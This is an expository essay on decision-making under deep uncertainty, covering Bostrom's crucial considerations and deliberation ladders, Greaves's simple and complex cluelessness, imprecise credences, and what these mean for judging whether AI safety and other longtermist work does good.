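# Cluelessness, crucial considerations and the sign of AI safety work

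## Crucial considerations and uncertainty about an action's sign

Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action's total effect is good or bad, rather than not knowing how large the effect is. A doctor who prescribes a well-tested drug may be unsure how much it will help, while a government that buys a new weapon to deter a war may be unsure whether the purchase makes war less likely or more. Doubt about the sign is more serious, because if an action is harmful, putting more effort into it does more harm. The problem is most acute for people who try to improve the long-term future, including those who work to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because the effects they care about most will come too late for them to check.

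The philosopher Nick Bostrom provided terms for discussing this problem in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a July 2014 talk at an Oxford conference on effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Bostrom imagines a walker in a forest with a map and a compass. She is making sensible small adjustments, such as refining her bearing and working out how much water she can pour away to lighten her load. Then she notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, so the needle could be pointing anywhere and her careful readings are worthless.

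Bostrom defines a crucial consideration as one that, if taken into account, would "overturn the conclusions we would otherwise reach" about where to direct our efforts. He also gives a narrower definition for people who already have a fixed standard of evaluation, such as the utilitarian standard of the greatest total well-being. They pursue that standard through high-level subgoals, such as preventing human extinction, and a crucial consideration is one that radically changes the expected value of pursuing such a subgoal. Outside that setting he uses the looser definition, because an argument might overturn utilitarianism itself.

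### Credence and expected value

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who draws blind from an urn of ninety marbles, and knows that thirty of them are red, should have a credence of 1/3 that she will draw a red one. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability: E = Σ p(ω) f(ω), where ω runs over the ways the world could be, p(ω) is the credence in ω, and f(ω) is the value of the action's outcome in ω. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of 0.01 × £300, or £3.

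Suppose a policy will do either 100 units of good or 90 units of harm. With a credence of 0.5 in each outcome, its expected value is +5. If the credence in the good outcome falls to 0.45, the expected value falls to −4.5. A shift of five percentage points is enough to change whether the policy is worth adopting, even though the stakes are the same. A crucial consideration can change credences in this way, or it can add an outcome that the calculation had left out.

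At a credence of 0.5, nobody knows whether the policy will turn out well, but its expected value is positive, so someone who goes by expected value should adopt it. Expected value can therefore guide a person who doesn't know how things will turn out. That guidance becomes doubtful when she has reason to distrust the credences behind it.

### The nanotechnology ladder

Bostrom uses the term "deliberation ladder" for a sequence of crucial considerations about the same subgoal that point in alternating directions. His main example is whether to support more funding for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of molecules. Several steps in this ladder come from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*.

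Each new consideration can reverse the conclusion about whether to fund nanotechnology. Its promised advances in medicine, manufacturing and clean energy are a reason to fund it. But it could also give armies and terrorists new weapons of mass destruction, which might threaten humanity's existence, and that is a reason not to fund it. However, if the technology is possible, somebody will almost certainly build it. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will build it first, which is a reason to fund it after all.

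The fourth step accepts this but adds that the responsible countries are already ahead. More money would only bring the technology sooner and leave less time to prepare for its dangers, so they should not add any. The fifth step is also based on preparation time, but it concludes that these countries should push as hard as possible immediately. Hardly anyone is preparing now, and serious preparation will begin only once a massive project is under way. A project that starts early starts from a lower technical base and takes longer to finish, which gives people more time to prepare.

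The sixth step is to oppose extra funding for nanotechnology, because superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) should come first. Superintelligence or ubiquitous surveillance might arrive before nanotechnology and remove or reduce its dangers, whereas nanotechnology would do little about the dangers of AI. Bostrom assumes that a civilization that does not collapse will eventually develop every generally useful technology, so it must face all these dangers and can choose only the order. The seventh step is to drop the opposition to funding for political reasons. Nanotechnologists will dislike people who campaign against their budgets, and other scientists may think the campaigners anti-science. A small group that can barely affect national funding would lose its chance of persuading researchers to add safeguards.

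Unlike the earlier reversals, the seventh step does not overturn the previous step's judgement about the technology. The sign of an action can differ from the sign of what it promotes, so someone can think that nanotechnology should arrive later and also think that campaigning for delay would backfire.

Bostrom sees no reason to suppose that the seventh step is the last, and the slides of the talk, which replace nanotechnology with an unnamed "X-Tech", leave an eighth entry blank. Someone who reasons with expected values should weigh all seven arguments together rather than follow the latest one. Some are weak, such as the fifth, which depends on a guess about what makes people take a danger seriously. But Bostrom's sequence doesn't include a method for weighing the arguments, and the repeated reversals are some evidence that important considerations are still missing.

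### Why impartial aims are prone to ladders

People with ordinary aims (a healthy family, a successful career, some relaxation) seldom meet considerations that overturn their plans. Bostrom's first explanation is that billions of people have pursued such aims and seen the results, and evolution may have fitted human preferences to opportunities that humans can recognise. A utilitarian cares equally about billions of years of future, distant galaxies and civilizations far more advanced than ours, and nobody has experience with those.

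He adds three more reasons. The utilitarian goal is sometimes hard even to understand, for instance if the universe is infinite and already contains infinite value. Humanity may also be fairly near a pivot point in history, such as the arrival of superintelligence, close enough to see the forces involved but too far away for the right response to be clear. And thinkers may have found the conceptual tools for such questions only recently, so discoveries are still coming quickly. Of the four reasons, the lack of feedback seems to matter most, because someone who is wrong about the year one million won't find out, as she usually would if she were wrong about her career.

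The two kinds of aim also differ in how much weight they give to scale. Hardly anyone thinks that raising a thousand children would be a thousand times better than raising one, but utilitarians do count in roughly that way, and so do many longtermists. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future largely determine which of our actions are best. (Greaves and colleagues call this "strong longtermism" and use the plain word for a milder claim, that we should be particularly concerned with the long-term future going well.)

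Their argument for it is mostly arithmetic. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, which would hold 10^17 people, so a 0.1% chance of surviving that long gives an expected 10^14, or 100 trillion. An asteroid defence system would cost $20 billion and cut the chance of an extinction-level impact this century from one in a million to one in two million, according to an estimate that Greaves and colleagues take from earlier work. Multiplying that reduction of one in two million by 100 trillion people gives 50 million lives saved in expectation, at $400 each.

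On the same figures, a change of 0.008 percentage points in the probability of extinction carries as much expected value as the lives of all eight billion people alive today, so a tiny change in extinction risk can outweigh all of an action's near-term effects. Greaves and colleagues also calculate that if £1 billion of grants lowered by 0.001% the chance of an AI catastrophe that left the future nearly worthless, a £10,000 donation would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives. The best short-term charities save about four lives for that money. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a companion paper gives a higher reasonable minimum for the expected future population, 10^24, because people might settle space or create digital minds.

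David Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)* opens a series arguing that estimates of this kind are inflated. Smaller estimates would weaken the case for prioritizing the far future, but they would not help determine whether an action does good or harm. The same calculation applies to harmful grants, so one that raised the chance of extinction by one in two million would mean 50 million fewer lives in expectation. The value of survival is also open to dispute. Greaves and colleagues accept that extinction might be no loss, or even a gain, if morality is about making people's lives good rather than creating new good lives, or if future lives will be bad on the whole. They reply that even these views give us reason to influence the values of advanced AI systems, since those systems could last indefinitely.

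### Signposts

If single projects are hard to judge, it may be easier to start with a few broad quantities. Bostrom draws an analogy with chess programs, which cannot calculate every line of play to the end of the game. They look perhaps a dozen moves ahead and score the resulting position with a simple formula for material, mobility, king safety and control of the centre. For utilitarians he proposes a similarly simple rule of thumb called maxipok: maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is extinction, or anything else that permanently destroys most of the future's potential value. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* later challenged maxipok, arguing that the rule's main defence is the assumption that the future will almost certainly turn out either close to worthless or extremely good. If middling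 futures are also likely, avoiding catastrophe is not all that matters, and verdicts that rest on maxipok lose some support.

Maxipok is still too abstract to guide action, so Bostrom looks for "signposts", which are parameters such as the pace of a particular technology. He first asks only whether more or less of a parameter would be better, and leaves for later how much a given effort could change it. With a good signpost, it is easy to tell whether a project raises or lowers the parameter, and there is strong reason to be sure whether more of it would be better. Expected value meets only the second condition, because everyone who aims at it wants more of it but nobody can easily see which projects provide it. The number of people in a lecture room meets only the first, since anyone can count them but it is hard to say whether more would be better.

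Bostrom called his own verdicts very tentative. He wanted computer hardware to progress more slowly, because faster computers would probably bring AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare, and might let people build it by brute force without understanding what they were doing. But he said that someone who expected nanotechnology to wipe out humanity soon might want to gamble on AI as early as possible. He wanted AI itself to come a little later than it would by default, and the leading project to be years ahead of its nearest rival so that it could slow down at the end and add safety measures. He also wanted faster work on keeping a superintelligent system under human control (the control problem).

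Nick Bostrom was hesitantly against promoting whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on his book *Superintelligence*, lists conditions that would favour promoting it, including pessimism about whether humans can solve the control problem unaided.

Whether AI should be developed faster or slower also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are already alive. If they have 40 years left on average and a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400, launching it at once lengthens their expected lives unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds about 97%. In fuller models, he often finds it best to move quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it in full. He does not retract the 2014 conclusion.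 In a note above the paper's forum version, he explains that he set aside the analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk, and that other important factors bear on which timeline would be best overall.

Bostrom had no verdict on economic growth in 2014, and the research he cites in the 2026 paper has not settled the question. Jones (2016) showed that a society which values safety more as it gets richer may do best to restrain growth. Aschenbrenner (2020) argued that faster growth could get humanity through a dangerous period sooner, and so improve its chances of long-run survival even if near-term risk rose.

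The most unsettling example in the talk is a trivial one, in which a secretary in Oxford's computer science department sets up a mailing list so that colleagues no longer have to type in every address. This takes almost no effort and saves everyone time. But the department may contribute to AI, and making it slightly more efficient may bring AI slightly sooner. Bostrom thinks the secretary may well have made the world worse in expectation. Nobody could measure or rule out a rise of one in a trillion in the chance of extinction. With 100 trillion expected future people, such a rise would mean 100 lives lost in expectation, a large loss compared with the time saved on typing.

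AI safety projects face the same difficulty. Bostrom gives "solutions to the control problem" a plus sign on his list and "artificial intelligence" a minus sign. A single research project may advance both, and the list includes no way to weigh one against the other.

### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom had no crisp answer to the possibility of undiscovered crucial considerations. He suggested doing a little of each of the following:

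- Avoid hasty action, especially action that nobody can undo.
- Invest in analysis that might find the missing considerations.
- Change one's expected values by less than a striking new argument seems to demand, since another may follow.
- Divide influence among moral theories, as if each sent delegates to a parliament in proportion to its probability.
- Give more weight to near-term and convenient objectives while one's altruistic reasoning remains unstable.
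- Build civilization's capacity to deliberate wisely, with more emphasis on the propensity to use powers well than on the powers themselves.

He described the last as vague but apparently robust, and admitted that a further crucial consideration could count against it too. People still dispute whether analysis and capacity-building escape the problem.

### Imprecise credences

In the talk, expected values keep changing as new arguments come in. The evidence may never have supported a single expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of a person who must state her credence that the global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. If she answers 0.75, it is hard to say why she shouldn't answer 0.75001 instead. Some philosophers conclude that a rational person may, or even ought to, have imprecise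 credences, which are modelled by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. This set is called her representor. The encyclopedia compares it to a committee, in which each function represents one member's opinions and the committee as a whole represents hers.

In the urn with thirty red marbles, the other sixty are blue or yellow in a proportion she doesn't know. Her credence in red is still 1/3, but her credence in blue covers the whole range from 0 to 2/3. She is offered a ticket that costs £100 and pays £300 if the marble drawn is blue. The ticket's expected value is −£100 under the function that gives blue a probability of 0, and +£100 under the function that gives it 2/3. With one precise credence, the expected value would be positive, negative or zero, but across her whole set of functions it has no single sign.

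Sign uncertainty about work to reduce AI risk could take either of two forms. A funder may have a definite credence that a grant will backfire, in which case she can decide by expected value, even though the grant may turn out badly. Or her evidence may support a range of credences so wide that the grant's expected value is positive on some and negative on others. In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves distinguishes simple from complex sources of this kind of ignorance, and other philosophers argue that we should suspend judgement because of considerations nobody has yet thought of.

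## Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves's *Cluelessness* (December 2016) replies to an argument against consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. The philosopher James Lenman had argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that people know far too little about consequences for this view to be true. Greaves answers that the acts Lenman discusses pose no problem for someone who chooses by expected value. She thinks a different kind of decision does pose one, and her main example is donating to charity.

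### Lenman's objection

Lenman imagines a bandit named Richard, who raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. Richard kills everyone except a pregnant woman named Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Hitler would never have existed if Richard had not spared her. If only consequences count, perhaps Richard should have killed her.

The coincidence is smaller than it looks, because most people of Angie's time who had any descendants in the twentieth century had Hitler among them. Derek Shiller notes in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* that Hitler's family tree has on the order of 2^100 places at the level of Angie's generation. That is vastly more than the number of people then alive, so the same people must each fill many places.

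Philosophers call an act identity-affecting if it changes which people will later exist, as killing, sparing and matchmaking obviously do. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* sets out Lenman's argument about such acts. Their foreseeable consequences are tiny compared with the consequences that nobody can trace, so if consequentialism is true, it is almost impossible to tell whether such an act is right. Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust was dramatically identity-affecting, so a consequentialist could not tell whether it was wrong. But anyone can tell that it was wrong, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

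The difficulty also affects non-consequentialists. Greaves points out that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, even if it also gives weight to promises or rights. If nobody ever has any idea which of two acts will have better consequences, no theory can take consequences into account.

### Objective betterness

Greaves distinguishes two senses in which one act can be better than another. An act is objectively better if its actual consequences, over all of time, are better. It is subjectively better if its consequences have higher expected value, given the agent's credences when she decides. Greaves thinks Lenman is right about objective betterness.

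Greaves gives the example of someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. The foreseeable effect is a small benefit to the old lady. To conclude that helping is objectively better, one has to assume that the combined unforeseen effects would not outweigh that benefit.

Some philosophers have defended this assumption by supposing that effects fade with time. G. E. Moore suggested this cautiously in 1903, and J. J. C. Smart wrote in 1973 that remote consequences die away like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that even a trivial act probably changes who will exist. Helping someone cross a road slightly changes when both people reach every later point on their journeys, so they delay or speed up other pedestrians, who do the same to others. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm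 fertilises the egg. The different child lives a different life, which affects who meets whom and when, so the number of changed identities grows with each generation. Most of what one child does and the other would not have done matters more than the original help.

Another defence accepts that the remote effects are large but supposes that the good and bad ones cancel out. Greaves calls this simply false, because of a result about random walks. Suppose that an act has n remote effects, each worth either +1 or −1 with equal probability and independently of the others. Their sum is zero on average, but its average distance from zero is about √(2n/π). That distance is about 80 units for 10,000 effects and about 800 for a million. Most of the effects do cancel, but the remainder is still much larger than a foreseeable benefit of one unit.

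In the walk of 10,000 steps, the chance that the good and bad effects exactly balance is about 0.8%. Otherwise the sum is as likely to be negative as positive, and any negative sum outweighs the single unit of foreseeable benefit. The chance that helping the old lady is objectively better is therefore about 50.4%. Greaves acknowledges that real effects are not all the same size or independent, but only an odd pattern of dependence would reliably bring the total back to zero.

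Greaves assumes determinism in this part of the paper. Shiller argues that if chance events are common, effects do fade after all. In a chancy world, helping the old lady leaves open one huge set of possible futures, and walking past leaves open another. He thinks both sets are like large random samples from the same population, so they contain nearly the same proportion of futures with, say, a genocide in the next century. Similarly, putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck before a fair shuffle does not change the chance of drawing it afterwards.

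On this view, an ordinary act may shift the probability of a genocide by around 10^-20, which Shiller does not count as a massive effect. But with the Global Priorities Institute's figure of 10^24 expected future people, a shift of 10^-20 in the chance of extinction is equivalent to 10,000 lives. Someone who accepts figures like that still needs a reason to think the tiny shifts are as likely to be good as bad.

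Alan Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, objects more basically that objective betterness may compare what actually happens with an alternative that has no definite outcome. Suppose you help the old lady when you could have gone to the pub. If the world is chancy, there is no truth about how the first coin toss after your arrival at the pub would have landed, still less about which children people would have conceived. Determinism doesn't help much, because "if you had gone to the pub" leaves open the exact millisecond at which you would have walked in, and a millisecond might decide whether the following centuries contain saints or tyrants. One repair Hájek considers is to assess acts by subjective or evidential probabilities. Greaves does this too, so his argument is a bigger problem for her definition of objective betterness than for her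 reply to Lenman.

### How remote effects drop out of expected value

There are countless stories in which helping an old lady leads to an extra murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. Greaves says each has an exact and equally plausible counterpart in which walking past her leads to the dictator. She calls ignorance of this kind simple cluelessness.

Let A1 and A2 be the two acts and E1 and E2 two possible remote outcomes. Let p be the credence that A1 would lead to E1 and A2 to E2, and let q be the credence in the reverse. These possibilities contribute (p − q) × (V(E1) − V(E2)) to the difference between the acts' expected values, where V is the value of an outcome. If p and q are equal, the contribution is zero, however much E1 and E2 differ in value. In the random walk, the remote effects have an expected value of zero, so helping the old lady has an expected value of +1, even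 though the chance that it turns out better is barely above one half.

The two stories cancel only if our credences in them are exactly equal. Suppose the dictator would kill ten million people and each story has a probability of one in a billion. Each story then adds 0.01 expected deaths, one to helping and the other to not helping. If the story about helping were 10% more probable than its counterpart, helping would cause 0.001 more expected deaths than not helping, which probably outweighs the benefit to the old lady.

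When the question is about expected value, Greaves broadens "foreseeable" to include any effect that one has clear overall reason to think more likely on one act than on the other, as well as effects that one can predict with reasonable confidence. Only effects that meet neither condition are excluded. For example, an asteroid defence system will almost certainly never save humanity, but it makes survival slightly more likely, so its effect on extinction risk counts as foreseeable.

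The philosopher Fred Feldman argued that using expected value makes the problem of cluelessness worse, because nobody could estimate the expected value of an act's consequences to the end of time. Greaves agrees that nobody could, but says that a decision requires only the difference in expected value between two acts, and that most of the future contributes nothing to that difference.

Lenman also suggests that a foreseeable benefit gives only a weak reason to act when the unseen stakes are much larger. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes reply that a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are at stake. This seems right, because a benefit adds the same amount to expected value however large the other stakes are.

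### The principle of indifference

Lenman's main reply is that the calculation depends on a principle of indifference. This principle requires equal credences in mutually exclusive propositions that are evidentially symmetric, meaning that you have no more reason to believe one than another. For example, if you know only that somebody is about to toss a coin, it requires a credence of 1/2 in heads.

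In its general form the principle leads to contradictions, because you can divide up the possibilities in more than one way. Suppose you know only that I am about to take a book from my shelf and that its cover has a single colour. Your credence in red should be 1/2 if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but 1/5 if you divide them into red, green, blue, yellow and something else. Neither division is obviously the natural one. The same problem is harder to dismiss with continuous quantities. If a cube's side could be anything up to 2 cm, indifference about its length gives a probability of 1/2 that the side is no more than 1 cm. But the cube's volume could be anything up to 8 cubic centimetres, and indifference about volume gives the same possibility a probability of 1/8.

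Many philosophers have therefore abandoned the principle. Greaves thinks this is an overreaction, because the contradictions show only that the unrestricted principle is false, and almost any true principle is a special case of some false generalisation. Giving up all indifference reasoning would also leave some sensible decisions without justification. Statisticians who interpret a medical trial usually start from a "flat" prior, a set of initial credences that favours no hypothesis. A patient who rejected all such assumptions would have no grounds for following her doctor's advice. Elinor Mason had made a similar point in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), where she conceded that nobody can defend the principle independently but argued that practical rationality as a whole depends on it.

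Greaves admits that she cannot state the correct restricted principle of indifference, and relies on the judgement that it clearly applies to the old lady's case. That judgement is hard to resist, because rejecting it means allowing someone to be 90% confident that helping, rather than walking past, would produce the dictator, even though they admit they have no reason to think so. The medical comparison is weaker support. After a large trial, many different starting credences lead to nearly the same conclusion, so a rough version of indifference is enough in medicine. But the argument about remote effects needs exact equality, which has to come from the perfect match between the two stories.

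Joanna Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) answers Lenman differently. She argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, which gives people good reason to adopt strategies based on them. This helps when people can observe a pattern's consequences, but we have no record of effects a thousand years away.

### Complex cluelessness

Some decisions lack the matching pairs of stories. Greaves defines complex cluelessness about two acts, A1 and A2, by three conditions:

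- CC1: There are some reasons to expect that A1's unforeseeable consequences would systematically tend to be much better than A2's.
- CC2: There are also some reasons to expect the reverse, with A2's coming out much better than A1's.
- CC3: It is unclear how to weigh the two sets of reasons against each other.

Greaves concedes that "some reasons" and "systematically tend" are less precise than one would like. The important word is probably "systematically". There are reasons to think that saving children's lives generally affects population size, but nobody has a reason to think that helping old ladies generally leads to dictators.

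The Against Malaria Foundation gives away insecticide-treated bednets in places with malaria, and charity evaluators have long ranked it near the top for cost-effectiveness. In slides for a lecture on the paper, Greaves supposes that $3,000 of nets saves the life of one child under five. If the child gains 60 years of healthy life, each year costs only $50. The trials behind such estimates give reasonably good evidence about malaria deaths, but they leave out nearly everything that happens afterwards.

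The first thing they leave out is the effect on population. A child who survives adds one person for perhaps 60 years and will probably have children. But when fewer children die, parents also tend to have fewer children, so saving lives might eventually make the population smaller. Even if the effect on population size were known, it would still be unclear whether a larger population is good. More people might strain resources, or they might bring more ideas and faster economic growth.

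Other effects are political and do not depend on how many children survive. Greaves cites Emily Clough's 2015 worry that when foreign donors pay for front-line health services, governments in poor countries may do less to provide good services of their own, and their citizens may stop demanding them.

At a student conference, Greaves (2020) gave a fuller version of the case. If humanity lasts for thousands more generations, she said, the effects on later population will almost certainly outweigh the 60 or so years that the child gains, even in expected value. She also mentioned effects on economic growth, peace and conflict, and existential risk. She called herself "thoroughly clueless about even the sign" of these effects.

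Suppose, using invented figures, that the later effects of saving a child are worth either 6,000 extra years of healthy life or 6,000 fewer, and that p is the credence that they are good. Saving the child then has an expected value of 60 + 6,000 × (2p − 1) years. If p is exactly 0.5, the later effects cancel and the 60 years remain. If p is below 0.495, the expected value is negative. If the evidence supports any p from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected value ranges from −1,140 to +1,260 years, and the 60 years that the trials measured make little difference to either end of that range.

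Greaves argues that no plausible principle of indifference applies here, so none can fix p at 0.5 and rescue the original estimate. There are reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, but this symmetry is only superficial. The arguments that the world has too many people and that it has too few draw on different evidence, and one of them may well be stronger. Inconclusive arguments about a claim do not require a person to be 50% confident of it, just as a juror who has heard conflicting evidence does not have to put the chance of guilt at exactly one half.

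More detailed estimates reduce cluelessness only partly. Greaves noted in 2020 that the charity evaluator GiveWell had essentially counted only the deaths of young children in its 2012 analysis of the nets. By 2020 it also included non-fatal illness, stillbirths, savings on treatment, weaker immunity to malaria and mosquitoes' growing resistance to insecticide. Greaves praised the improvement, but said that it only slightly moves the boundary between what people know and what they are clueless about, because the analysis still includes basically nothing about population size in later generations.

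### Whether the problem runs deep

According to Greaves, this kind of uncertainty leads many people who are otherwise drawn to effective altruism to give little or nothing, because they are not confident enough that their donations do good. Others give, but less than they could afford. Greaves herself gave only £10 or £20 a month until a student told her about GiveWell, whose research made her confident enough to consider giving 10% of her salary. Her later doubts are about what that research leaves out, but she insists that she still values evidence.

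In the last part of the paper, Greaves becomes less sure that she has found a deep problem. She models complex cluelessness with imprecise credences and compares three criteria of permissibility for people who have them, but allows that a sceptic may be right that everyone should settle on precise credences. She then observes that many everyday decisions meet her three conditions. Her examples include a government deciding whether to go to war and a person deciding which degree or job to choose, whether to have children, or whether to give up caffeine. In each case there are good arguments on both sides and no standard way to weigh them.

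Most people use their judgement in such cases and carry on, and someone paralysed by every inconclusive argument would seem unwell. Greaves concludes that either would-be donors who hold back out of cluelessness are making the same mistake as the person who cannot choose a job, or her three conditions do not identify what is troubling them.

Part of the difference may be psychological. Greaves suggests that doubt is especially galling to a donor because she is making a voluntary sacrifice only to do good. A donor can also easily respond to doubt by keeping her money, whereas a graduate has to do something after university. These differences don't make the donor's evidence worse than the graduate's.

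A better reason to treat them differently is that "unclear how to weigh" is a matter of degree. The graduate knows people who have taken both kinds of job and can see how they are doing, so experience has corrected her weights, even if they are still rough. Nobody has observed the effects of a malaria programme over a thousand generations. This difference in feedback is essentially Bostrom's explanation of why ordinary aims produce fewer crucial considerations. It suggests that cluelessness about the distant future is more severe than the everyday kind, although both have the same structure. It also limits how much everyday choices can reassure us, because a person's success in picking jobs by judgement is evidence only that her judgement works for jobs.

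### Whether the distinction collapses

Elaine Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's simple cases are actually complex. Old ladies may tell their grandchildren about kind strangers, and the grandchildren may grow up more charitable as a result. Some may become effective altruists, whose donations Greaves treats as a complex case. Yim thinks that research in psychology and social science will probably uncover systematic effects like this for most acts that affect other people. Because a chain of such effects is likely to include a complex one, she concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

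The example is better than it may first seem, because this story has no exact counterpart. Grandchildren are clearly less likely to become more charitable because a stranger walked past their grandmother than because a stranger helped her. The story could also end badly, since more charity may mean more surviving children and a larger population, and perhaps faster technological development and more existential risk. Even the choice between helping on a Monday and helping on a Tuesday is not perfectly symmetrical, because people may use social media more on one of those days, and a kind act may then reach more people.

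The secretary in Bostrom's example, who sets up a mailing list in a computer science department, is another case. Setting up the list is as trivial as helping someone across a road, but there is a specific reason to think that it speeds up AI, and no equally good reason to think that not setting it up would do so.

The best reply is to apply the distinction to considerations instead of whole acts. Greaves often writes of simple and complex "cases", which invites Yim's objection, but her abstract distinguishes simple from complex *sources* of cluelessness, and one act can have both. The story about the dictator cancels out because it has an exact counterpart. The story about the grandchildren has no such counterpart, so it still counts. If the remaining reasons clearly favour one act on balance, they count as foreseeable effects under Greaves's wider definition, and the agent can include them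 in her estimate. She faces complex cluelessness only if they conflict and she cannot tell how to weigh them.

This saves the distinction, and Greaves's reply to Lenman still deals with the butterfly effects, which matters because his argument relies on them. But it no longer follows that ordinary acts of kindness are free of cluelessness. Greaves also cannot dismiss the remaining effects as too small to matter if she accepts the longtermists' figures. On those figures, as with the mailing list, a rise in extinction risk too small to measure would outweigh the benefit of helping someone across a road.

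Critics who agree that simple cases are rare can draw opposite conclusions. Yim concludes that cluelessness is everywhere. One could equally say that uncertainty comes in degrees, that people already handle mild cases sensibly, and that severe cases need more caution but no new theory. Yim's argument does not decide between these views. It shows that the two kinds of source usually occur together, but not how an agent should weigh conflicting reasons once the symmetrical ones have cancelled out.

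### How far Greaves restates Bostrom's worry

Greaves's paper came out two years after Bostrom's talk, and both concern the danger that remote effects will reverse a judgement about what does the most good. But Greaves does not cite Bostrom. She mainly cites philosophers who had argued about Lenman and the principle of indifference, along with writers on imprecise credences and popular books on effective altruism by William MacAskill and Peter Singer. Both worked at Oxford University, where Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute when he gave the talk and Greaves was a professor of philosophy. By 2020 she directed the university's Global Priorities Institute.

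Their ideas overlap most after several steps of a deliberation ladder. Someone who has heard all seven arguments about nanotechnology has reasons to think that funding it would make the future better and reasons to think it would make the future worse. If she cannot tell how to weigh them, her situation meets Greaves's three conditions for complex cluelessness. The same can be true of a safety project that also advances AI itself. Its effects on safety and on AI progress work through different mechanisms and are supported by different evidence, so a funder cannot simply assume that they cancel out.

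A ladder can also occur without complex cluelessness, as in the first steps of another of Bostrom's examples. A citizen plans to vote for the better candidate in a national election, then decides not to bother because one vote is so unlikely to matter. She changes her mind again when she considers that the result will affect millions of people, so even a chance of one in several million of deciding it is worth a trip to the polling station. The conclusion has reversed twice, but the last argument includes a way to weigh the one before it, which is to multiply the chance by the stakes. Later steps are harder to weigh. If she stays at home, her friends may think her disloyal, which would reduce her influence, or her sophisticated reasons may impress them, and no obvious calculation settles which.

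Greaves's cases involve considerations that people already know about but find difficult to weigh, whereas Bostrom is most worried about the next consideration, which nobody has found. A complete list of every consideration relevant to malaria nets would resolve Bostrom's worry, but Greaves's might remain, since the list need not include weights. If every known argument favoured a particular project, the project would not meet Greaves's conditions for complex cluelessness, but Bostrom would still ask what everybody had missed. The two problems are therefore related but distinct. Greaves also gave a test, which Bostrom had not, for when remote possibilities can be left out of the calculation.

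We can also apply that test to Bostrom's worry, although Greaves does not. If undiscovered considerations are as likely to count in favour of a project as against it, they produce simple cluelessness and contribute nothing to the project's expected value. But they may not be symmetrical, because there may be reasons to think that the considerations people have already noticed are a biased sample of those that exist, without any clear indication of which way the bias runs. Anthony DiGiovanni and others connect the two problems in their work on unawareness, which examines what credences a person can justify when she has not conceived of some of the possibilities.

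## The view that a best guess settles the choice

A funder who can't see how to weigh the reasons for and against a grant can usually still estimate how likely it is to do good. On the standard view of rational choice, that estimate is enough for her to decide. Orthodox subjective Bayesians hold that a rational agent has a single probability function, which gives a precise credence to everything that bears on her decision, and that her better option is the one with the higher expected value on that function.

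Greaves calls this view the sceptical response because it doubts that complex cluelessness is a distinctive problem, though she allows that it may be right. On this view, two people with the same evidence may settle on different probability functions and so may disagree about a grant, but each still has guidance, and neither has a rational basis for feeling paralysed.

Mogensen (2019) calls this view "the Naïve Response" in *Maximal cluelessness*. He thinks that a precise probability distribution over the indirect effects of malaria nets would radically understate how uncertain we are. He objects that the evidence doesn't warrant any particular number, which is a worse problem than the number being hard to work out.

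A defender of precise credences can reply that a credence of 0.5 does not imply much knowledge. Someone may have a credence of 0.5 in heads both for a coin she has tested thousands of times and for a coin she knows is bent but has never seen tossed. Her uncertainty about the bent coin is deeper, and this shows in how she would respond to evidence. Ten heads in a row should barely change her credence for the tested coin, but should change it a great deal for the bent one.

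### Credal fragility

Suppose a funder is considering a project meant to make AI safer. She has a credence of 55% that it would make the long-term future 100 units better and 45% that it would make it 100 units worse. Doing nothing counts as zero. The project's expected value is 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 100 = +10, so she should fund it. If she were certain that it would work, its expected value would be +100. Her doubt about the sign reduces the expected value by nine-tenths but leaves it positive.

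A second funder has the same credences but formed them quickly, whereas the first has studied the field for years. The first funder expects that nothing she could read would move her credence below 54% or above 56%, so the expected value would stay between +8 and +12. The second thinks a month of study would leave her at either 75% or 35%, with each equally likely. (The average has to be 55%, because if she expected to end up higher on average, she should already be more confident.) The project's expected value would be +50 at 75% and −30 at 35%.

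The second funder's credence is fragile and the first funder's is resilient, but the project currently has an expected value of +10 for both. If they must decide today, both should fund it. Fragility affects whether to decide today. If the second funder can wait, and would refuse the grant after bad news, a month of study raises the expected value of her choice from +10 to +25, before counting the cost of the study. The first funder would gain nothing by waiting.

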